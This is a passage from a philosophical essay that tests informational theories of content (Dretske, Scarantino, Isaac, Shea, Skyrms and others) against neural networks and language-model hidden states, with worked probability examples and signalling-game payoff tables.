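The reconstructions got worse with depth, and the error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. But even the final layer, with one number per class, preserved the colours and rough positions of objects. In one test, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green and to blue, and could reconstruct the colour precisely from the final layer. Most of this information was in the small values for classes outside the network's top five predictions.

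A reconstruction can also contain details that the activations do not carry. When Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted older image descriptors computed from greyscale pictures, the second network often coloured the grass and sky correctly, because it had learned what colour they usually are. On the strict account, those descriptors do not carry the colour, since grass can be brown. The recoloured apple is better evidence that activations carry colour, because a network relying on the usual colours of things would not make an apple blue.

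Text raises the same issue. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, and search engines use embeddings to find passages with similar meanings. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess a passage from its embedding, compute the embedding of the guess, and use the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess. The first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds, with a search over several candidates at each step, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word from one embedding model (a token is a word or part of a word). From an OpenAI model, it recovered 60.9% of passages of up to 32 tokens, but only 8% of passages of up to 128 tokens.

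### The injectivity theorem

These failures might mean that the embedding has lost the information, or only that the method cannot find it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that distinguishes these two possibilities for the internal states of language models. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, and the vector the model computes at the last token of a prompt. If training starts from random weights and runs for a finite number of gradient steps of ordinary size, then with probability 1 no two different prompts that fit in the model's context window give the same vector.

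In the proof, the squared distance between the vectors for two different prompts is a function of the weights. If every component of the network is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. At least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different vectors, so the distance is zero only on a set with no volume. Random starting weights therefore have probability 0 of falling in this set, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent does not move them into it.

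This holds even though some components of a transformer map different vectors to the same output, because the number of possible prompts is finite. Similarly, if you scatter finitely many points on a sheet of paper and project them onto a line at a random angle, you lose a dimension, but almost certainly no two points land on the same spot.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the vectors for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none that matched. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again none matched. Their algorithm recovers a prompt one token at a time by trying candidates until the resulting vector matches the original. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the states of GPT-2 Small, in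 28 seconds each on average. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position in a layer, so efficient recovery from the last vector alone remains an open problem.

The theorem assumes real numbers of unlimited precision, whereas computers round them. The model Llama-3.1-8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. Choosing a token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so choosing a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000. There are therefore more possible prompts of that length than possible vectors, and some prompts must share a vector. Nearly all of those possible prompts are gibberish, though. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions on large sets of prompts, but finds that the gaps between vectors can shrink substantially with longer contexts and coarser rounding.

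If no two prompts that a model might actually receive produce the same last vector, that vector makes the exact prompt certain. Critics of the strict account usually object that hardly any signal gives anything a probability of 1. Here the probability is 1, and the account has the opposite problem, because the vector carries every fact about the wording of the prompt. Like the buzzer that matches a single photograph, it carries only one thing about the prompt in digital form, the complete text. The same is true at every layer, so by Dretske's rule all the layers have the same content and none of them ever misrepresents the prompt.

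*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, so the full list of probabilities also identifies the prompt. The model loses this information only when it picks one token, since many prompts lead to the same choice.

AlexNet is different, because it must map many images to the same final state. An input image of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours takes over 1.2 million bits, while the final layer's 1,000 numbers, at 32 bits each, take only 32,000. But the final layer still carries much more information than the class of the object, so it doesn't carry "apple" in digital form either.

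### Smaller candidates for digital form

A defender of Dretske could say that we should have looked at something smaller than a layer. A single unit seems more promising because it outputs only one number. We counted the dog unit as firing when its activation was above a threshold, but we chose that threshold, and later layers receive the number itself. If the activation differs slightly on each of the 1,000 images, every value carries the information that the input is one particular image. A 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 values, so with enough images, two must produce the same one. But images that all produce the value 3.14 may have nothing else in common, so a unit can lose a great deal of information without having recognised anything.

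AlexNet's units have a built-in threshold, because they output exactly zero when their total input is negative. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that setting all the non-zero activations in the first fully connected layer to one fixed value hardly changed the images reconstructed from them. This gives some reason to treat "on" and "off" as the unit's informative states. If we do, the digital content of "on" is that the image is one of those that turn the unit on, and these need not be the images of dogs.

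A direction in activation space gives one number for each input, as a unit does, so it also needs a threshold. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for any 4,097 prompts and any division of them into two groups, some direction and threshold will separate the groups, unless the prompts' activation vectors are arranged in some special way. We could find one direction that separates prompts about dogs from the rest, and another that sorts the same prompts according to coin tosses. Each would carry its grouping in digital form for those prompts, so digital form alone can't explain why only the first is interesting.

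The remaining candidate is whatever later layers respond to. This is close to the speedometer example, where the gear-change device responds only to which of four ranges the reading falls in. We could group activation vectors that have the same effect on the rest of the network, and treat the differences within a group as information that the network does not use. In a language model, however, different prompts lead to different output probabilities, so if we require exactly the same effect, each group contains vectors from only one prompt. If we require only that the chosen token be the same, the groups are large, but the content becomes something like "a prompt after which this model writes *the*".

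Approximate sameness is more useful. Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to embeddings and found that search results got only about 2% worse, while reconstruction quality fell to 13% of its original level. Evidently, the search relied on coarse differences between embeddings, while the exact wording depended on fine ones. According to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), it is an open question how the information recoverable from a language model's states relates to the directions used for prediction. Looking at what later layers respond to seems to me the best of these options, but it requires deciding how much difference to ignore. It also selects content by use, and information only limits the choice.

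Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, raised a general form of this difficulty. He argued that what counts as digital depends on which states and possibilities we include when we describe a system, so we can move Dretske's boundary between perception and cognition almost at will. We make such a choice when we describe the dog unit by its exact activation or only as on or off. Chater proposed that information processing turns information from an unusable form into a usable one. This account suits language models better, because successive layers could make different facts easy to use even if every layer carries the whole prompt.

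### Training as a learning period

Networks might seem to avoid the objection about when learning ends, because engineers stop training a network at a definite step and then freeze its weights, whereas a child never stops learning about birds.

Knowing exactly when training ended does not make the connection between the dog unit and dogs perfect, since the unit may fire on wolves right up to the last step. Freezing the weights also makes Cummins's question about earlier errors easier to answer. We can show the final network a badly lit horse and see whether the unit fires. If it does, it would also have fired on that image when training ended, because the weights have not changed since then.

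One could instead count only the images in the training set. Suppose a different unit fired only on dogs throughout that set. Relative to those images, its firing carried the information that the image showed a dog, so if it later fires on a horse, that is an error. But the outermost information is more specific, namely that the image is one of the training images on which the unit fired. If that is the content, the unit also misrepresents every new photograph of a dog on which it fires.

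Dretske could reply that membership of the training set is an accident and that only lawful connections count. But to establish a lawful connection, we have to consider what the unit would do with images outside the set, including the horse. Restricting the cases to the training set makes the content too narrow, and lifting the restriction brings back the disjunction "dog or badly lit horse".

Training may also end more than once. Developers often train a language model on general text, freeze it, and later train it again on conversations or particular tasks. A unit might have become sensitive to dogs halfway through the first stage and changed little since. The timing of the final freeze may have depended on the developers' budget, and it gives no special reason to assign the unit its content at that point.

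## Graded accounts: information as a change in probability

On the strict account, a single badly lit horse can stop the dog unit's firing from carrying the information "dog or wolf". Graded accounts avoid this all-or-nothing result by holding that a signal carries information about something if it changes how probable that thing is.

### The case for dropping probability 1

The best reason to drop the requirement comes from research on how animals learn. In experiments that Stegmann describes, the psychologist Robert Rescorla exposed rats to tones and electric shocks. When a shock came with 40% of the tones and never without one, the rats formed the strongest possible association between the two. They learned almost as well when only 20% of the tones came with a shock. But they hardly learned the association when the chance of a shock was 20% with or without the tone. The probability of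 a shock given a tone was 0.2 in both of the 20% conditions, but the tone made a shock more likely only in the first.

On the strict account, none of these tones carried the information that a shock was coming, so the account can't explain why some rats learned and others didn't. Dretske could reply that he was analysing knowledge, and that a rat that expects a shock after a tone doesn't know it is coming. But he also wanted to explain the mind in terms of information, and the rats' expectations developed from signals like these.

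Raising a probability is not enough for learning, though. Stegmann describes rats that have learned that a noise predicts a shock. If the experimenter then adds a light to the noise, the rats do not learn that the light predicts the shock too. Quail that fall ill after drinking blue water learn to avoid it, but they do not learn to avoid flavoured water in the same way.

### Scarantino's theory

Scarantino defines information as a relation between three things: a signal r, a state of affairs, and a set of background data d. The signal carries incremental information about s being F, relative to d, if and only if

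P(s is F | r and d) ≠ P(s is F | d)

The information is positive if the probability goes up and negative if it goes down. The data can be propositions that nobody knows, unlike the background knowledge in Dretske's definition. The rats' failure to learn about the light fits this definition well. If the data include the noise and what it predicts, the light leaves the probability of a shock unchanged, so it carries no information about the shock.

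An example from the statistician I. J. Good shows how much the data can matter. Suppose we know that we live in one of two equally likely worlds. One has 100 crows, all black, and the other has 1,000 black crows and one white crow. Each world also has a million other birds. Coming across a black crow then lowers the probability that all crows are black from 0.5 to about 0.09.

Scarantino distinguishes incremental information from the degree of overall support, which is the probability that s is F given r and d. If a test result raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.01 to 0.02, it carries one bit of positive information about the disease, but the overall support is only 0.02. Dretske's definition requires both a rise in probability and an overall support of 1.

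Scarantino measures incremental information by pointwise mutual information, relative to the background data. Dretske had proposed measuring the information a single signal carries about a state as the surprisal of the state minus the uncertainty that remains after the signal. Scarantino objects that the remaining uncertainty is an average over all the possible states, so it is the same for every state. When the dog unit fires, 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain about whether the image shows a dog, a wolf or something else. The surprisal is 2.32 bits for "dog" and 4.32 bits for "wolf". By Dretske's measure, the firing therefore carries roughly 2 bits about dogs and 4 bits about wolves, even though it leaves the probability of a wolf unchanged.

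The informational content of a signal, for Scarantino, consists of the change in probability and the overall support for every possible state of the source. For the dog unit, with the 1,000 images as background data, it looks like this:

| The image shows | Probability beforehand | Given firing | Change (bits) | Given silence | Change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | 0.20 | 0.95 | +2.25 | 0.0125 | −4.00 |
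| a wolf | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| something else | 0.75 | 0 | −∞ | 0.9375 | +0.32 |

On the graded account, unlike the strict one, the unit's silence carries information. Reporting the overall support is useful because the logarithm can make an important change look small. Raising a probability from 0.9 to 1 makes the outcome certain but counts as only 0.15 bits, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as 1 bit.

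Scarantino accepts that his theory abandons two of Dretske's aims. It doesn't reduce knowledge to information, since a belief that rests on a mere rise in probability may be false. It also makes information relative to data that a recipient might have. He compares information to velocity, which is relative to an observer but still objective. The comparison holds only if a signal and a set of data determine a single correct probability, which subjective Bayesians deny.

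### Isaac's vectors

Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, argues that Shannon's theory already contains an account of content. On this view, the natural meaning of an event e is a vector with one entry for every possible event:

⟨log P(e₁|e)/P(e₁), log P(e₂|e)/P(e₂), …⟩

The philosopher Brian Skyrms had proposed the same kind of vector for signals between a sender and a receiver. Isaac traces the vector's entries to Alan Turing's codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Unlike Shannon, Turing had to work out what intercepted messages meant and which Enigma settings had encoded them, so he needed to measure how strongly a string of symbols supported one hypothesis over another.

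The vector for smoke has high entries for fire and low visibility, and perhaps a negative one for thunderstorms. In a world that was always on fire and only sometimes smoky, smoke would not mean fire, because it would not make fire more probable. Events with similar meanings, such as dark clouds and low air pressure, have vectors that lie close together. The vector for the dog unit's firing contains the three changes in the table, an entry of 2 bits for "dog or wolf", and entries for the activity of other units, since Isaac allows any event to carry information about any other.

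Isaac finds support in the work of John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy, who built word vectors from counts of which words appear near each other in a large body of text. They tested different kinds of vectors on tasks such as synonym questions from an English examination. The best vectors used pointwise mutual information with every negative value set to zero. Vectors that kept the negative values did worst.

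Isaac attributes this failure to a shortage of text, which can make words seem to avoid each other when they don't. That may be right, but the evidence is still weaker than it looks, because the successful vectors omit everything a word makes less likely, which Isaac's theory counts as part of the content. The vectors also concern what words indicate about other words, which Isaac agrees is different from what words conventionally mean about the world.

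On Isaac's account, the dog unit makes no mistake when it fires at a wolf. Its firing means that a dog is 4.75 times as probable as before, and this remains true whatever the image shows. Isaac suggests that error might arise when the probabilities change. Suppose we move the network to a sanctuary where 90% of the images show wolves and 10% show dogs, and the unit still fires on 95% of the dogs and 20% of the wolves. Firing now makes a dog only about 3.5 times as probable, so the old vector is wrong. But the vector is just as wrong when the unit fires at a dog, so this can't be the error of mistaking a wolf for a dog.

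### Correlations that hold for a reason

If all the coins in someone's pocket happen to be silver and you know this, you can infer that a coin is silver from the fact that it is in the pocket. Scarantino counts this as natural information. He thinks a signal can carry information even if it will not continue to do so.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea requires a reason for the correlation. According to his 2007 definition, which Stegmann quotes, R carries the correlational information that C obtains if and only if, for a common natural reason within some region of space and time,

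chance(C | R) > chance(C | not R)

The probability of a dog is 0.95 when the unit fires and 0.0125 when it doesn't, presumably because the network's weights make the unit respond to visual features that most dogs share. The firing therefore carries the correlational information that the image shows a dog. It also carries the information that the image shows a dog or a wolf, but not that it shows a wolf.

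Scarantino objects to the words "information that". If a sign raises the probability of something from 0.01 to 0.02, it seems wrong to say that it carries the information that the thing is so. Another difficulty is that if each firing inherits the information that firings of its type carry, then the unit's ten firings at wolves carry the false information that there is a dog. Stegmann reports that the philosopher Daniel Kraemer regards this as a major problem for Shea, because most philosophers hold that natural information can't be false.

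Ruth Millikan helped to start this approach with an account of imperfect but non-accidental correlations, and later gave it up. She objected that a correlation has no definite strength until we choose a reference class, the population over which we take the probabilities. She also pointed out that some signs occur only once, such as the fizzing of a particular bomb, which is a sign that it will explode. Scarantino answers that a rational degree of belief doesn't require repetition, so the fizzing can still raise the probability of an explosion.

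In 2013, Millikan proposed replacing correlations with non-accidental patterns. A correlation is a small pattern that keeps recurring, but a very detailed pattern can recur only once nearby and still be unlikely to have recurred by accident. Scarantino takes her to hold that a signal carries the information that s is F only if the signal and s's being F belong to such a pattern and s really is F. On this reading, if flu caused Johnny's fever, the fever isn't a sign of measles, however closely fever and measles are correlated.

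Scarantino replies with an invented example in which fever raises the probability of measles from 0.1 to 0.99 and lowers that of dengue from 0.1 to 0.0001. If a patient with a fever turns out to have dengue, then on Millikan's account the fever was a sign of dengue, even though it made dengue a thousand times less likely. Millikan could require a positive correlation, as Scarantino suggests, but fever would still be a sign of flu in a patient who has flu, even if it raised the probability of flu only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

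The dog unit gives a similar result. On a wolf image, its firing carries the information "wolf" if a non-accidental pattern links the firing to wolves that look like dogs. If we also require a positive correlation, the firing carries neither "wolf" nor "dog" on wolf images, though it may carry "dog or wolf". Either way, the same activation carries different information on different images, and later layers can't respond to that difference if this activation is all they receive.

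### Sequences and counterfactuals

In *Natural probabilistic information*, Kraemer (2015) accepts that much of the interesting information in natural signs is probabilistic, but argues that single signs do not carry it. For one firing to carry the information that the image is probably a dog, Dretske's definition would require the firing to give a probability of 1 to the claim that a dog is probable. This would require objective probabilities of probabilities, which Kraemer finds implausible. He concludes that only sequences of signs carry probabilistic information. The unit's 200 firings together might carry the information that 95% of the images show dogs, though no single firing carries the information that its own image probably shows one. This is a difficulty for explaining behavior, because a rat has to respond to one tone at a time, and a network usually has to classify one image at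 a time.

Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin (2006) defined information without using probabilities. As *Information Without Truth* (Scarantino and Piccinini 2010) describes their theory, a signal carries information about o being G if and only if the signal would not have occurred had o not been G. So if a signal has occurred and carries this information, o is G. The theory excludes cases where the condition is met only because o had to be G.

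When the unit fires at a photograph of a dog on an otherwise empty lawn, the firing carries the information that there is a dog, because without the dog the photograph would have shown only grass and the unit would not have fired. But if the dog was standing in front of a wolf that could also set off the unit, the unit might have fired without the dog, so the firing does not carry that information. If the unit fires at a wolf in an otherwise empty enclosure, the firing carries the information that there is a wolf. The information carried by the unit's firing therefore depends on the photograph.

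In *Shell games, information, and counterfactuals* (2008), Scarantino objects that the theory misses some genuine cases of information. In Dretske's shell game, for example, a peanut is under one of four shells, and you already know that two are empty. You lift a third, find nothing, and so learn that the peanut is under the fourth. But it need not be true that if the peanut had not been under the fourth shell, it would have been under the third. The counterfactual does not take into account what you already knew, so the peanut could have been under one of the first two.

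### Conjunctions and chains

Dretske defended the requirement of probability 1 by arguing that a signal that carries two pieces of information should also carry their conjunction, and that information should pass along chains of signals. Accounts based on raising probability give up both principles.

Suppose someone tells you that a fair die shows a two or a three. This raises the probability of "one or two" from 1/3 to 1/2, and it does the same for "one or three". The signal therefore carries positive information about each description, but it rules out their conjunction, which is true only if the die shows a one. Someone who has Scarantino's full list of probabilities for every face won't be misled, but someone who knows only that the signal raised both probabilities might be. The case is more awkward for Shea's definition, because it implies that the signal carries the information that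 the die shows a one or a two, and also the information that it shows a one or a three.

Positive information can fail to pass along a chain in the same way. Suppose that our network also has a canine unit, which fires on all 250 images of dogs and wolves, and a wolf unit in a later layer, which fires on 40 of the wolves and nothing else. The wolf unit's firing raises the probability that the canine unit fired from 0.25 to 1. The canine unit's firing raises the probability of a dog from 0.20 to 0.80. Each link carries 2 bits of positive information, but the wolf unit's firing lowers the probability of a dog to zero.

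This can't happen if C gives no further information about A once we know whether B occurred. In that case,

P(A|C) − P(A|not C) = [P(B|C) − P(B|not C)] × [P(A|B) − P(A|not B)]

If both differences on the right are positive, the one on the left is also positive but no larger than either of them. Information then fades along the chain, as Suppes expected, without changing sign. The wolf unit example violates the condition because that unit must also receive information about the image from something other than whether the canine unit is on. This is common in neural networks, where a unit usually has inputs from many others.

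The counterfactual theory preserves conjunction, at least if we evaluate counterfactuals in the usual way, by looking at the possible situations most similar to the actual one. If a signal would have been absent without A, and would have been absent without B, then it would have been absent if either had failed to hold. But the theory violates the Xerox principle. Suppose a visitor rings the doorbell and a dog barks. Without the ring there would have been no visitor, and so no barking. Without mains electricity there would have been no ring, but the visitor would have knocked and the dog would have barked anyway. The barking therefore carries information about the ring, and the ring about the electricity, but the barking doesn't carry information about the electricity.

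Millikan's requirement that information be true excludes the worst results, because a signal then can't carry two incompatible pieces of information. It doesn't guarantee that information combines or passes along chains, since non-accidental patterns at each step may not add up to a non-accidental pattern overall.

### The rule of maximal mutual information

Since firing changes the probability of many things, a theory of content still has to choose among them. Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith proposed that a state represents whatever it depends on most strongly. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, set out Usher's version as two conditions. A state R represents S if and only if

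P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other candidate S′, and

P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other representational state R′.

Together, these conditions select the pair with the highest pointwise mutual information. Dogs are more likely than wolves or other things to make the dog unit fire, with a probability of 0.95 compared with 0.2 for wolves. If no other state of the network makes a dog more probable, the unit represents dogs. The rule therefore gives the unit a definite content and allows it to misrepresent an image, as it does when it fires at a wolf.

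However, the result depends on the list of candidates. If the images include 40 spaniels and the unit fires on all of them, spaniels are more likely than dogs in general to make it fire, so "dog" no longer meets the first condition.

Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, defends a version that uses average mutual information. The dog unit carries 0.59 bits about whether the image shows a dog and 0.54 bits about whether it shows a dog or a wolf, so "dog" is the better candidate of the two. But the unit carries 0.72 bits about whether the image contains a visual pattern of the kind that makes it fire, which is the unit's entire entropy and so the most any candidate can score. Heemskerk avoids such results by restricting the candidates according to what the system does, such as recognising faces, and what its senses can distinguish. But then the system's function excludes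 many candidates before we measure any information.

Artiga and Sebastián argue that this problem is general. A state in the brain's face area usually depends more strongly on earlier visual activity than on faces, because faces affect it only through that activity. The rule then implies that the state represents the earlier activity. Eliasmith excludes events that are computationally related to the state, but some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body. Sebastián and Artiga add in *Information and Metacognition* that the rule can't distinguish a state that represents a moving red object from one that represents the brain's own representation of movement.

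They also describe predators that avoid honeybees and the harmless droneflies that mimic them. If both insects cause the same brain state equally often, neither meets Usher's first condition. If droneflies cause it slightly more often, the state represents droneflies, which makes it hard to explain why the predator stays away. Artiga and Sebastián object that killing some bees could be enough to change the content of an animal's mental state. The objection doesn't apply to Usher's first condition, because the probability of the brain state given a bee doesn't depend on how many bees there are. It does apply to average mutual information, which depends on how common each insect is.

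Another objection is that the rule allows only one state to represent each thing. Vision and hearing can both represent the path of a moving object, but under the rule, only the one that makes that path more probable would represent it. Two identical dog units would tie, so neither would represent dogs. Allowing approximate ties would leave us unable to distinguish a state that represents either bees or droneflies from one that represents bees but is often mistaken. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that a theory of content also needs functions, or something like them.

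### Information without truth

Scarantino and Piccinini argue that a signal can carry information about something being the case even when it isn't. When children ring the doorbell and run away, the ring still carries information *about* a visitor being at the door, because it makes a visitor more probable, but it doesn't carry the information *that* a visitor is there. Similarly, when the dog unit fires at a wolf, it can carry information about a dog being present without carrying the information that one is.

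Luciano Floridi argues that false information isn't information, developing Dretske's comparison with decoy ducks, which aren't ducks. Scarantino and Piccinini answer that false information could equally be like a false proposition, which is still a proposition. Floridi also imagines replacing every true sentence in a chemistry book with its negation. He argues that if falsehoods counted as information, the book would have lost none. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that the book could have lost the particular information it used to contain and still contain the same amount.

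Floridi's examples concern language, which has content. Whether we call a false sentence "information" is largely a choice of words, provided we can still say that the sentence is false. The choice matters more for natural information. Mingers and Standing (2017), in *What is information?*, still defend a theory on which information is objective and true, which suits anyone who wants information to yield knowledge. But the rats' behaviour depends on how probable the tone makes a shock, whether or not a shock follows on that occasion.

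Graded accounts can keep a limited connection with truth. On Scarantino's and Isaac's accounts, a signal carries information about probabilities, and that information is correct even when the likely event doesn't happen. This preserves Grice's distinction between natural information and content, but it also means that the dog unit's firing on images of wolves isn't false. Shea's definition does make that firing false, but it doesn't explain why the unit's content should be "dog" rather than "dog or wolf", which would make the firing true.

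## Signalling-game accounts: content between a sender and a receiver

Graded accounts cover how the dog unit's firing changes probabilities, but not what the rest of the network does afterwards. Signalling-game accounts add a receiver, which acts on the signal and does well or badly as a result. Some of them use the receiver's success or failure to explain why a signal means "dog" rather than "dog or wolf".

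### Lewis's game and Skyrms's version

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis described a game for two players. Nature picks a state of the world at random. The sender observes the state and chooses a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an act. The state and the act together determine each player's payoff. In the simplest version, each state has one right act, and both players receive the same reward if the receiver performs it and nothing otherwise.

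Lewis's best-known example is the lantern code of the American Revolution, which Planer and Godfrey-Smith also use in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern in the tower if the British came by land and two if they came by sea, and Paul Revere was to prepare accordingly. The sexton's rule and Revere's rule form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither man could do better if he alone changed his rule. The opposite code would have worked just as well, so the meaning of one lantern is a matter of convention. There is also an equilibrium without communication, in which the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere ignores the tower and makes the best all-purpose preparations he can.

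Lewis assumed that the players are rational and know a good deal about each other. His game therefore can't explain where content comes from in the first place, since knowledge already has content. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, replaced rational choice with evolution and simple learning. In one of his models, the share p of a population that follows rule A changes at the rate

dp/dt = p × (u − v)

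u is the average payoff to followers of rule A, and v is the average payoff across the whole population. Rules with above-average payoffs become more common. With two equally likely states, two messages and two acts, almost every starting population ends up with one of the two perfect codes.

In another model, the sender has an urn for each state, containing balls marked with messages, and the receiver has an urn for each message, containing balls marked with acts. Each player draws a ball to choose a message or an act. If the act suits the state, each player puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. In the simplest game, this process leads to a perfect code with probability 1.

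Communication is harder to establish when one state is much more common than the other. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, explain that populations then often settle on sending the same message in every state, because receivers already do well enough by always choosing the act that suits the common state.

### Skyrms's content vector

Skyrms represents the informational content of a signal σ as a vector, with one entry for each state in the game:

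⟨log₂ P(S₁|σ)/P(S₁), log₂ P(S₂|σ)/P(S₂), …⟩

Each entry is the pointwise mutual information between the signal and one state, as in the vectors of Isaac.

Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The four states are a nearby eagle, a nearby leopard, a nearby snake, and no predator. If these states were equally likely beforehand, a call with the vector ⟨1.0, 0.26, −1.32, −1.32⟩ gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A second call, with the vector ⟨1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞⟩, gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0.

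Both calls have informational content, but only the second rules out any states. For Skyrms, a signal that rules out some states also has propositional content, the kind we can express with a "that" clause. Its propositional content is the disjunction of all the states that remain possible, so the second call means that there is an eagle or a leopard.

Dretske's strict account is thus a special case of Skyrms's. Given the second call, the probability of "eagle or leopard" is 1, so the call carries that information in Dretske's sense. It carries no more specific information about which of the four states obtains, so relative to this list of states it carries "eagle or leopard" in digital form. Skyrms also describes how the probability is divided between the two predators.

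### False content

Birch points out that Skyrms's propositional content can never be false. For the second call to be false, a monkey would have to give it when there was a snake, for example. But Skyrms identifies probabilities with frequencies, so a single such call would raise the probability of a snake given the call above zero. The content would then weaken to "eagle, leopard or snake", which would be true on that occasion too.

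Birch's solution is to treat a signal's propositional content as the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual behaviour. At a separating equilibrium, senders use a different signal for each state.

Birch applies this to the Philip Sidney game, in which an animal that is either needy or healthy can signal to a relative, who decides whether to give it water. Signalling lowers the sender's payoff by c, and giving lowers the relative's payoff by d. The water is worth a to a needy animal and a smaller amount b to a healthy one. Because the two are related to degree r, the sender also loses rd when the relative gives. A healthy animal therefore gains from a successful signal only if b is greater than c + rd. If it is, there can be an equilibrium in which needy animals always signal, healthy ones sometimes do, and the relative sometimes gives. The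 signal then rules out neither state, so on Skyrms's account it has no propositional content. But if c rose until c + rd lay between b and a, only needy animals would signal. Birch concludes that even in the first equilibrium the signal means "needy", and that it is false when a healthy animal sends it.

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, describe a problem case for Birch's proposal. There are three equally likely states, three messages and three acts. The sender uses message 1 in states 1 and 2. In state 3 it uses message 2 one time in a hundred and message 3 otherwise. In the nearest separating equilibrium, each message goes with the state of the same number, so on Birch's account message 2 means state 2, even though the sender uses it only in state 3 and the receiver always responds to it with the act that suits state 3.

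Skyrms and Barrett instead determine a signal's content from situations in which sender and receiver have the same interests. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the *Photinus* males that respond. If we counted every use of the flash, it would mean "a *Photinus* female ready to mate, or a hungry *Photuris*", and would never be false. But between *Photinus* females and males, whose interests align, the flash is correlated with readiness to mate. Readiness to mate is therefore its content, and the flash is false when a *Photuris* female sends it.

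They also simulated how lying could develop. A sender and a receiver first learned an alarm signal by the urn method. The sender then had chances to raise a false alarm and profit when the receiver fled. It typically learned to do so, and its lies worked in about 90% of cases. But if such chances arose much more than a quarter of the time, the lies eventually destroyed the signal's meaning.

Artiga objects in *Models, Information and Meaning* that this account seems to make mistakes impossible once a game between players with shared interests has reached equilibrium. Skyrms and Barrett can reply that actual usage only approximates an equilibrium, and that infrequent departures from it are errors. Frequent departures are a greater difficulty. Artiga, Birch and Martínez, in *The Meaning of Biological Signals*, mention Birch's example of adult pied babblers, which use their "food" call to lead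 young birds away from predators. Both sides benefit, so they seem to have a common interest. If this happened often enough, Skyrms and Barrett's rule would apparently give the call the content "food or predator", and the adults would no longer be deceiving their young.

### Functional content

Informational content does not depend on what the receiver does. If Revere had always made the worst possible preparations, one lantern would still have carried the information that the British were coming by land. Shea and colleagues therefore define a second kind of content, functional content, which consists of the states that help to explain why sender and receiver keep using a signal as they do.

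The definition applies only if a selection process, such as evolution or learning, keeps the system at an equilibrium. The receiver must also respond differently to the signal M than to at least one other signal.

1. Find each player's baseline, which is its average payoff if there are no signals and the receiver always performs the act that is best for the receiver on average.
2. For each state in which the sender uses M, work out how far each player's payoff exceeds its baseline, given the receiver's response to M. If both exceed it, take the smaller excess. Otherwise the state scores zero.
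3. Multiply each state's score by the probability of that state given M.
4. Divide the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.

One of their examples has three equally likely states but only two messages. Sender and receiver get the same payoffs:

| | Act A1 | Act A2 | Act A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State S1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State S2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State S3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

At the best equilibrium, the sender uses M1 in S1 and S2, and M2 in S3. The receiver responds to M1 with A1 and to M2 with A3. The average payoff is (7 + 4 + 10)/3, or 7.

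Without signals, always performing A1 or always performing A2 would yield 11/3 on average, and always performing A3 would yield 12/3, so the baseline is 4. When the sender uses M1 in S1, the payoff is 7, which is 3 above the baseline. When it uses M1 in S2, the payoff is 4, equal to the baseline. Shea and colleagues write a signal's informational content simply as the probabilities of the states given the signal. For M1, this is ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩, or "S1 or S2". The functional content of M1 is ⟨1, 0, 0⟩, or "S1". For M2, both vectors are ⟨0, 0, 1⟩.

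M1 is therefore false half the time, because the sender uses it in S2 as often as in S1. Shea and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and describe a later example as the first in which a signal is sometimes false. This would be a strange kind of falsehood, since it misleads nobody. A receiver who knew exactly how the sender used M1 would still perform A1.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. If A1's payoff in S2 were 4.1 instead of 4, the baseline would stay the same, S2 would have an excess of 0.1, and the functional content of M1 would become about ⟨0.97, 0.03, 0⟩. The vector would hardly change, but its summary in words would become "S1 or S2", and M1 would always be true. The vector is therefore more informative than the summary.

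The definition works better for deception. In another of their examples, males display to females, who gain 2 by mating with a high-quality male, 0 by mating with a low-quality one, and 1 by refusing. At one equilibrium, half of the displaying males are of low quality, and females accept half of the displays. The display rules out neither kind of male, so it has no propositional content on Skyrms's account. But a female's average payoff from her response to the display is 1.5 when the male is of high quality and 0.5 when he is not, against a baseline of 1. The functional content is therefore "high quality", so low-quality males who display are sending a false signal.

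Costly signals can be a problem for the baseline. The Sir Philip Sidney game has separating equilibria at which both players are worse off than without signals. No state then gives a payoff above the baseline, so the signal has no functional content, even though animals send it only when they are needy. Shea and colleagues suggest that a more local baseline might help, but they leave the question open.

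### Who divides up the states?
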